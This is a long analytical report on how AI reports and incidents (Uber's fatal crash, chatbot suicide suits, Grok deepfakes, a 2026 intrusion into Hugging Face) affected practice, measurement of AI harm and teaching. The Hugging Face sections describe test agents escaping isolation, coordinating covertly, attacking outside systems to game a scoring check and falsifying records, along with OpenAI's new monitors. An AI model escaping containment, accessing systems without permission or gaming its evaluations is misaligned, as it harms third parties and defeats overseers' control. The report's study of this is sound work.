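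In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects instead that the UN panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political. The panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, and Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the people who design and train them. He approves of one sentence in the UN report, which traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, but thinks the definition undermines it. He is right that the wording matters, especially for teaching, because students can learn to make better design decisions only if someone treats these as decisions. But the panel also writes at length about the few companies that control the technology, so it does not ignore human responsibility. Bengio and colleagues likewise discuss the pressure on developers to put speed before safety.

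Both groups say a little about what should happen. The UN panel calls regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and names a platform at the United Nations as a promising place for them. This is close to a recommendation, and it favors the panel's own parent organization.

The International AI Safety Report could have assigned tasks without proposing laws. For example, it could have asked companies to release the data behind their estimates of users in crisis, or asked universities and health agencies to carry out the missing population studies. Both requests would have addressed gaps the report lists.

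### What the reports offer to teachers

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report are written for governments, not for machine learning lecturers. The International AI Safety Report discusses education as a way to teach users to handle AI sensibly, so that they are less prone to manipulation or overreliance. It finds limited evidence that this protects people from manipulation, since those who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive. The UN panel's suggestions include AI literacy in schools and joint doctoral programs that would help poorer countries keep their specialists. The Institute of Medicine, by contrast, had asked professional societies for a safety curriculum.

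A lecturer could still find useful material in the 2026 edition, because it explains how some failures happen. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

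These examples show students a specific hazard in training methods that they can learn to look for, as the vial of concentrated drug did for hospital wards. They come from experiments, though, and Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how often the same faults injure people who use AI.

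## Has any publicized AI incident changed professional practice?

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, publicized incidents have identifiable victims and a company that people can hold responsible. Companies and governments responded to all four cases below. Some responses changed how engineers work, most clearly at Uber and OpenAI, but none required universities to teach anything.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg, 2018

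On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The facts are better established than in the other three cases because the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, examined the car and its data. In its 2019 report, the Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it switched, it started predicting her path again from scratch. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. The employee was watching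 a television show on a phone. The Board considered this the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety procedures a contributing cause.

Uber settled with the family within two weeks. When it returned to public roads in December, it put two employees in each car and left the cars' factory-installed automatic braking on. It also began setting up a formal safety management system, which the Board later told it to complete. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the employee who had been in the car during the crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

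The effect on law was weaker. The Board wanted federal regulators to require developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary. In 2021 the regulators instead ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars. By then they were also investigating crashes of ordinary cars with driver assistance, so Herzberg's death was at most one of their reasons. The Board made recommendations to Uber, the regulators, Arizona and an association of state licensing officials, but none to universities.

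### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, from 2025

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Other families have sued since. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) mentions several suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

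The deaths are established, and chat logs can show what the chatbot wrote. It is much harder to decide whether the chatbot caused a death, for the same reason that critics doubted the hospital figures. Despair may lead a person to spend hours with a chatbot, and that person might have died without ever using one.

Officials acted before the courts had settled this. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. OpenAI introduced parental controls the same month, and in October it said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's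 attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by what the company had done. That October, California also passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from 2027, to tell the state how often they refer users to crisis services.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleged, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, and many claims that resemble those in an earlier case against Meta. The states could reuse arguments they had developed against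 social media, which probably helps explain why they moved so fast.

### Sexual images made with Grok, 2026

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly, so nobody could seriously dispute what it had done.

The scale is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is of images rather than victims, and the group could not tell how many of the adults had consented.

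X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then said it would block such edits of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since December 2, 2026.

The EU could act this quickly because it was already amending its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, mainly to simplify the rules. Legislators added the ban in response to the scandal. The same amendment postponed the Act's safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

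Engineers elsewhere had little technical knowledge to gain from the case, because the main remedy was to refuse certain requests, which X could have done before releasing the feature.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, but it has led to more changes in engineering practice than the deaths or the images. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software, without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure their full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

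The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 were impossible, which the designers had not intended. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and then found a way onto the internet.

Three researchers from the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research studied what followed. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool the check. The researchers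 concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of other internal data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data. Hugging Face was the main victim, and for the wider public the incident was a near miss.

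OpenAI had several chances to prevent it:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to trace similar activity to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI removed their access and repaired the service, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed on July 7.
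- The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

This resembles the kind of organizational failure that *To Err Is Human* described. People at OpenAI had the necessary information, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI says it commissioned the independent report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, which is unusually good access.

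The terms were still restrictive. OpenAI chose the period to study, and the researchers did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the breach of OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced editing decisions. The records were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some small part.

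Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. The Herzberg case supports this demand, because the Board could decide what to examine and did not need Uber's permission to publish.

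OpenAI and METR also differ on the agents' purpose. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR emphasizes the scoring program. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### California's lawsuit and the count of 80 incidents

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion in early August, telling it to keep all its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On November 16 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and seeking court orders, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little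 supervision.

OpenAI's chronology partly supports this argument, especially the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. But the two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its own monitoring alerted it, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

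In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

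The count of 80 incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous the testing was. The opening of the complaint does not define a loss of control or divide the incidents by severity. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, which could be counted as one loss of control or 700. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tests. The count is still useful because it apparently comes from the company itself and makes the Hugging Face intrusion hard to dismiss as a freak event.

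OpenAI replied in a statement, quoted by Smalley, that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It also pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its stronger safeguards. The claim about other labs has some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organizations during tests. Four nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November list more examples in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). These include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, which news organizations attributed to an OpenAI agent, and a false report to the Philadelphia police, which they attributed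 to an Anthropic model.

This is a poor legal defense, since sharing a fault with its competitors does not excuse a company, but it is more interesting as an explanation. If several laboratories have the problem, the cause is probably a method they share, such as rewarding models for passing tests. A university course could teach students about a fault in a shared method, whereas carelessness at one company is mainly a matter for its managers and the courts.

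### What OpenAI changed

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one. On August 18, OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI announced the pause partly because of the intrusion and partly because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

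The new rules changed daily work in the laboratory:

- Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems.
- Automated monitors must watch all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work they monitor.
- If staff receive a top-level alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.
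- In training, OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and a known attack is easier to detect than a new one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

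The August measures were not enough. On September 20 another internal model escaped from a restricted training environment, and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In November OpenAI set out stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

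The 2023 pause letter called for every laboratory to stop for six months, but none did. Three years later, one company stopped some of its work because of an incident, first for two weeks and then for eleven days. Its competitors did not do the same. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

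### Why companies and governments move before courses

In all four cases, the first responses came within weeks. The times below are measured from the crash, the Raines' lawsuit, the first wave of Grok images and OpenAI's disclosure.

| Incident | First major change by the company | First action by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberg | Stopped road tests within a day | Arizona suspended Uber's testing after 8 days |
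| Raine | Parental controls after about 5 weeks | Warning from two attorneys general after 10 days |
| Grok | Limited the feature after about 2 weeks | Indonesia blocked Grok after about 2 weeks |
| Hugging Face | Had already restricted risky research runs | Letter from 15 attorneys general after 2 weeks |

A company can respond this fast because its managers can order a change, and they have good reason to when they face lawsuits, fines or a ban. Nobody can sue a computer science department for leaving a topic out of a course. Lecturers mostly decide what they teach, and no accreditor in computing has the power over them that the residency council has over American hospitals.

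The remedies also tend to be narrow. A second person in a car, a parental control or a block on certain images can prevent a repeat of the same incident, but a student would learn little about other systems from such a fix. The evidence often stays private, because companies settle with families, dispute the facts in court or redact their records.

Medicine was just as slow to change. Betsy Lehman's death shook Dana-Farber as soon as the cause became known, but more than a decade later few medical schools reported having an explicit safety curriculum.

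Single cases are sometimes taught in courses. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. It became a classic case in software engineering courses after Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993. The accidents harmed few people, but teachers could trace step by step how design decisions had led to them.

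The reports on Hugging Face come closer to this than anything from the other three cases. A lecturer could use them to show what may happen when developers reward agents for passing a test, include tasks that nobody can solve and give the agents no good way to stop. The redactions would make it harder for students to check the analysis.

### Has AI already had its decisive disaster?

Some people think AI safety will change only after a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Millions of people, many of them schoolchildren, watched seven astronauts die. A presidential commission traced the accident to a faulty seal and to an organization that had ignored its engineers' warnings. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two years while it changed their design and its safety procedures. No AI incident has had as many witnesses, led to as powerful an inquiry, or halted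 work for as long.

The opposing view is that the events of 2026 have already changed professional practice. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot", and it led to lawsuits, pauses and new rules within four months. It also fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, except that such failures are not rare if the count of 80 is right.

The events of 2026 seem to have decisively changed OpenAI's research practices, at least for now. The evidence that they changed practice in the rest of the profession is much weaker. Most machine learning engineers do not run thousands of agents that can attack software, and they can easily see the incident as a problem for a few large laboratories.

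A worse disaster would not necessarily improve teaching either. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators authorized no new reactor construction until 2012, though cost was also a reason. But the accident did lead the industry to change how it trained people. Within the year, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and later began to accredit their training programs. The institute could insist on better training long after the news coverage had ended.

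## Where has harm from AI been measured as a rate?

Only a small share of recorded AI incidents make headlines. Several organizations have each collected hundreds or thousands of incident reports, but their totals don't show how often AI causes harm because they have no denominator. Rates exist for only a few kinds of AI. The best evidence is on driverless cars, and it suggests that they cause harm at a lower rate than human drivers.

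### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors review it and group it with other reports of the same incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) counted 547 incidents in the database in September 2023. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, writes that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October.

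The OECD's total is about ten times as high. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026, and software compiles nearly all of them. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models then sort these into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30.

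The OECD's total includes possible harms as well as actual ones. Its entries for November 10, 2026 include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts. The software may also count a long-running story twice, because it tends to treat articles published more than four days after an event as reports of a new event.

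Human editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, but each entry adds one to the total regardless of how much harm was done. One is about software that skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another is about an American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. A third is about a ring in Taiwan that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

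Sorting the entries by type or severity requires further judgments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people. The hospital studies also had trouble with consistency among their reviewers.

### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

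The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

An increase in any of them raises the total. For example, if incidents rose by 50% in the year ChatGPT's weekly users went from 200 million to 700 million, incidents per user would fall by 57%. Many incidents don't involve a chatbot, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the total number of incidents can rise quickly while AI becomes safer to use.

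Recording can change just as much. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 of them are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the roundups, had noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research. The 148 also include older incidents, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021 that police allegedly based on facial recognition.

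Two databases of AI incidents can give very different totals for the same period. AIAAIC, a British-founded repository, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, about twice as many as the AI Incident Database had that September. Both relied on news reports sent in by the public, but AIAAIC also accepted controversies.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator, news coverage, is the wrong one for measuring risk, because more news about product launches would lower the share even if just as many people were hurt. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage, so it has the same limitation.

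The databases are still useful, because a single report can alert engineers to a kind of failure they had not thought of. Aviation uses its incident reports this way. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the mistake is to treat data collected for monitoring as if they were designed for comparison. A system with more users has more opportunities to fail, so its count of failures depends on both how safe it is and how widely people use it.

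### Driverless cars

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage anyway, so researchers can calculate its crash rate.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

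| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, and Waymo's cars had about 180. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the numbers were about 58 and 3. The figures count every such crash in which a Waymo car hit, or was hit by, another road user or object, no matter who was at fault.

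The comparison depends on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo's researchers took police crash records and mileage from the counties where its cars operate, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where the cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes, about 32% of the total, that go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

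One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the situation on the roads, which includes all these drivers. Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so a benchmark for them would be hard to construct. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has tested the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results for 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

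The results also apply only to the places and conditions where Waymo drives. Its main cities get little snow, and the benchmark does not account for the time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Driverless cars often have no passengers to injure, which lowers their injury rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The same effect must lower Waymo's injury rate to some extent. But it can't explain the fall in injuries to people outside the car, and Waymo had 93% fewer crashes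 that injured pedestrians.

### An independent check

Waymo calculated these rates itself. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company with the best data also has an interest in the result.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept 736 after removing duplicates, incidents on private property, cases in which a person was driving and events that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris.

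Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They judged that 22% of the crashes met or might have met the standard.

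Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate for Waymo that was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers crashes with injuries and includes later years. Waymo also adjusted its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area, which probably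 includes many quieter streets.

The researchers acknowledge that the reasonable-person test is subjective. Jang had a language model apply a written version of it, and the model accepted 26.8% of the crashes, compared with 21.6% for the researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower than that of human drivers. Unlike the hospital death figures, the main result therefore holds even with considerable disagreement over which cases to count.

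A more serious weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's model, which used only the text, classified just 7 of them that way. Jang thinks the model's answers reflected the companies' wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text, and their mileage figures also came from Waymo.

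The crash rates of other driverless taxi companies are unknown. Teoh and colleagues attributed 50 reportable crashes to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, but these counts cannot be converted to rates without mileage. A company with a poor record would have less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results may not be typical.

There are still too few miles of data to say much about deaths. Waymo's most serious category combines deaths with severe injuries, and Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in such rare outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data.

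These rates have had less influence on the industry than individual crashes. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programs. One killed Elaine Herzberg, and in the other a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

In October 2025, along with figures on psychosis and emotional attachment, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the rate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. The yearly total is unknown because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

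Like the other two percentages, this one measures exposure, because it counts people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It would be a useful denominator for a study of harm, since it shows how many people a bad answer could hurt. Researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly in these conversations and what happened to the users afterward. The outcomes would be much harder to learn, because OpenAI does not normally find out whether a user has died or gone to a hospital.

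Outsiders cannot check the count either, and because the behavior is so rare, small detection errors matter a great deal. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, two-thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

### Sexual deepfakes

The ten-country survey that the International AI Safety Report cites comes closer to measuring harm, because the researchers asked people what had happened to them. Of the more than 16,000 people surveyed, 2.2%, or about 350, reported sexual deepfakes of themselves.

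A survey can find victims who never went to the police or a journalist, and the number of respondents provides a denominator. Attribution is also easier than with a suicide, because a fake image is itself the harm and there is no need to rule out other causes. However, respondents may not be able to tell whether someone used AI or ordinary editing software to make an image.

The 2.2% could be too low, because many victims never find out that an image exists, or too high, because some people answer surveys carelessly. If one respondent in a hundred had wrongly said yes, almost half of the reported cases would be false. The figure also covers everyone affected by the time of the survey, not just new victims in a given year. The survey came before the wave of Grok images in early 2026, so the figure may already be too low.

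### AI in reports of patient harm

Medicine could in principle measure harm from AI with the reporting systems it set up for other errors. Taylor (2025), a researcher at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, tried this in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*. Hospitals in Pennsylvania must report safety events to a state database, which Taylor searched for events that involved AI. Taylor called the work a preliminary exploration.

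Taylor relied on reports that staff had chosen to write, whereas the New York researchers sampled hospital records at random. Calculating a rate for AI from such reports also requires a separate count of the patients whose care involved AI.

Staff will probably miss many of the events. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI oversight at Duke Health, as saying there is no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. Patients and staff may not even know that AI is in use. Duke is adding a box to its reporting form that staff can tick if an algorithm was involved. MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, already has something similar, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors center, called it "a weak solution" because people often blame something else.

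Ratwani also described simulations in which doctors reviewed AI-written draft replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. Doctors can't report errors they don't notice, so the mistakes most likely to reach patients are also the least likely to enter the database. Ratwani's team has found several errors per patient visit in the notes that AI systems write for doctors. That is a rate of errors, most of which may never hurt anyone.

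Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. If hospitals report AI incidents through the same systems, the data are likely to have the same problems.

### Is there an estimate of total harm?

Nobody appears to have published a credible estimate of all the deaths or injuries that AI causes. Researchers can't derive one from the incident databases, because a single entry may represent anywhere from no victims to 20,000, and because nobody knows what share of cases the news covers. To extrapolate as the Institute of Medicine did, they would need a random sample of occasions when people used AI, or at least a sample from each important use.

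Researchers would also have to decide which harms to attribute to AI. The OECD's definition covers harm to which AI leads "directly or indirectly", and its monitor lists 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident because the company was outsourcing work and adopting AI. With a definition this broad, the total would depend mostly on what the researchers chose to count. A narrow definition would leave out much of the fraud, since a scammer who uses a cloned voice might have succeeded with an ordinary phone call.

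A total for harm from AI could be large if it included only the harm, but much smaller, or even negative for some uses, if it accounted for what would have happened without AI. *To Err Is Human* counted the deaths that errors caused and did not subtract the lives that hospitals saved. Waymo does make something like that subtraction when it compares its cars with human drivers, and arrives at 841 fewer crashes with injuries.

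### Which measurement comes closest to the 1999 standard?

| | Counts actual harm | Denominator | Attribution | Preventability | Others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | In part | None | Based on news reports | Not judged | Yes, the entries are public |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Miles driven | Comparison with human drivers | Not judged | Mostly, but Waymo supplies the mileage |
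| ChatGPT users in crisis | No | Weekly users | None | Not judged | No |
| Deepfake survey | Yes, as victims report it | People surveyed | Victims' own judgment | Not judged | Others can repeat the survey |
| Pennsylvania reports | Yes, along with near misses | No count of AI use | Depends on staff noticing AI | Possible case by case | Only in part |

The research on driverless cars comes closest, and in some respects it is better than the hospital studies. Crash researchers can compare the total number of crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, so they don't have to judge the cause of each one, as the hospital reviewers did when they decided whether an injury was due to the patient's care. They have also published enough for critics to recalculate the result under different assumptions.

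Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% below that of human drivers, but the research doesn't assess how many of the remaining 180 or so crashes better software could have prevented. The breakdown by type gives some clues. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. To find out whether the cars could do more to avoid being hit, someone would have to examine the individual cases, as the doctors did in New York.

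The result is also of little use as a warning about AI in general, because it covers only one company's cars and is favorable. Researchers could obtain it because regulators required crash reports, the police had recorded human crashes for decades, and the company published its mileage. For chatbots, there is no general duty to report injuries, no agreed unit of use comparable to a mile, and no obvious human benchmark.

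## Have machine learning courses changed since 2023, and can the change be traced to these documents or incidents?

Universities have started courses on AI safety since 2023, mostly for students who already know some machine learning. It is much less clear whether the standard machine learning course has changed, because nobody seems to have tracked its content. Instructors who explain why they started a safety course usually cite the progress of systems like ChatGPT. There is little sign that the pause letter, the extinction statement, the International AI Safety Report or a particular incident prompted these courses.

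### What AI degrees require

The best evidence on degree requirements comes from the United States. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues built software that searches university websites for undergraduate AI programs. The study covered 569 institutions, which produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. Search engines suggested web pages, and a language model picked out the ones that belonged to computing departments. About a third of the first links were wrong, so people checked the links and replaced the wrong ones. The model then extracted each program's type and required courses, and the researchers checked every type by hand. By April 2026 they had found 73 majors and 89 minors in AI, and they could analyze the published requirements of 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

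Of the 66 majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require a machine learning course. Only 25 (37.9%) require a course on AI ethics, as do 21 of the 87 minors (24.1%).

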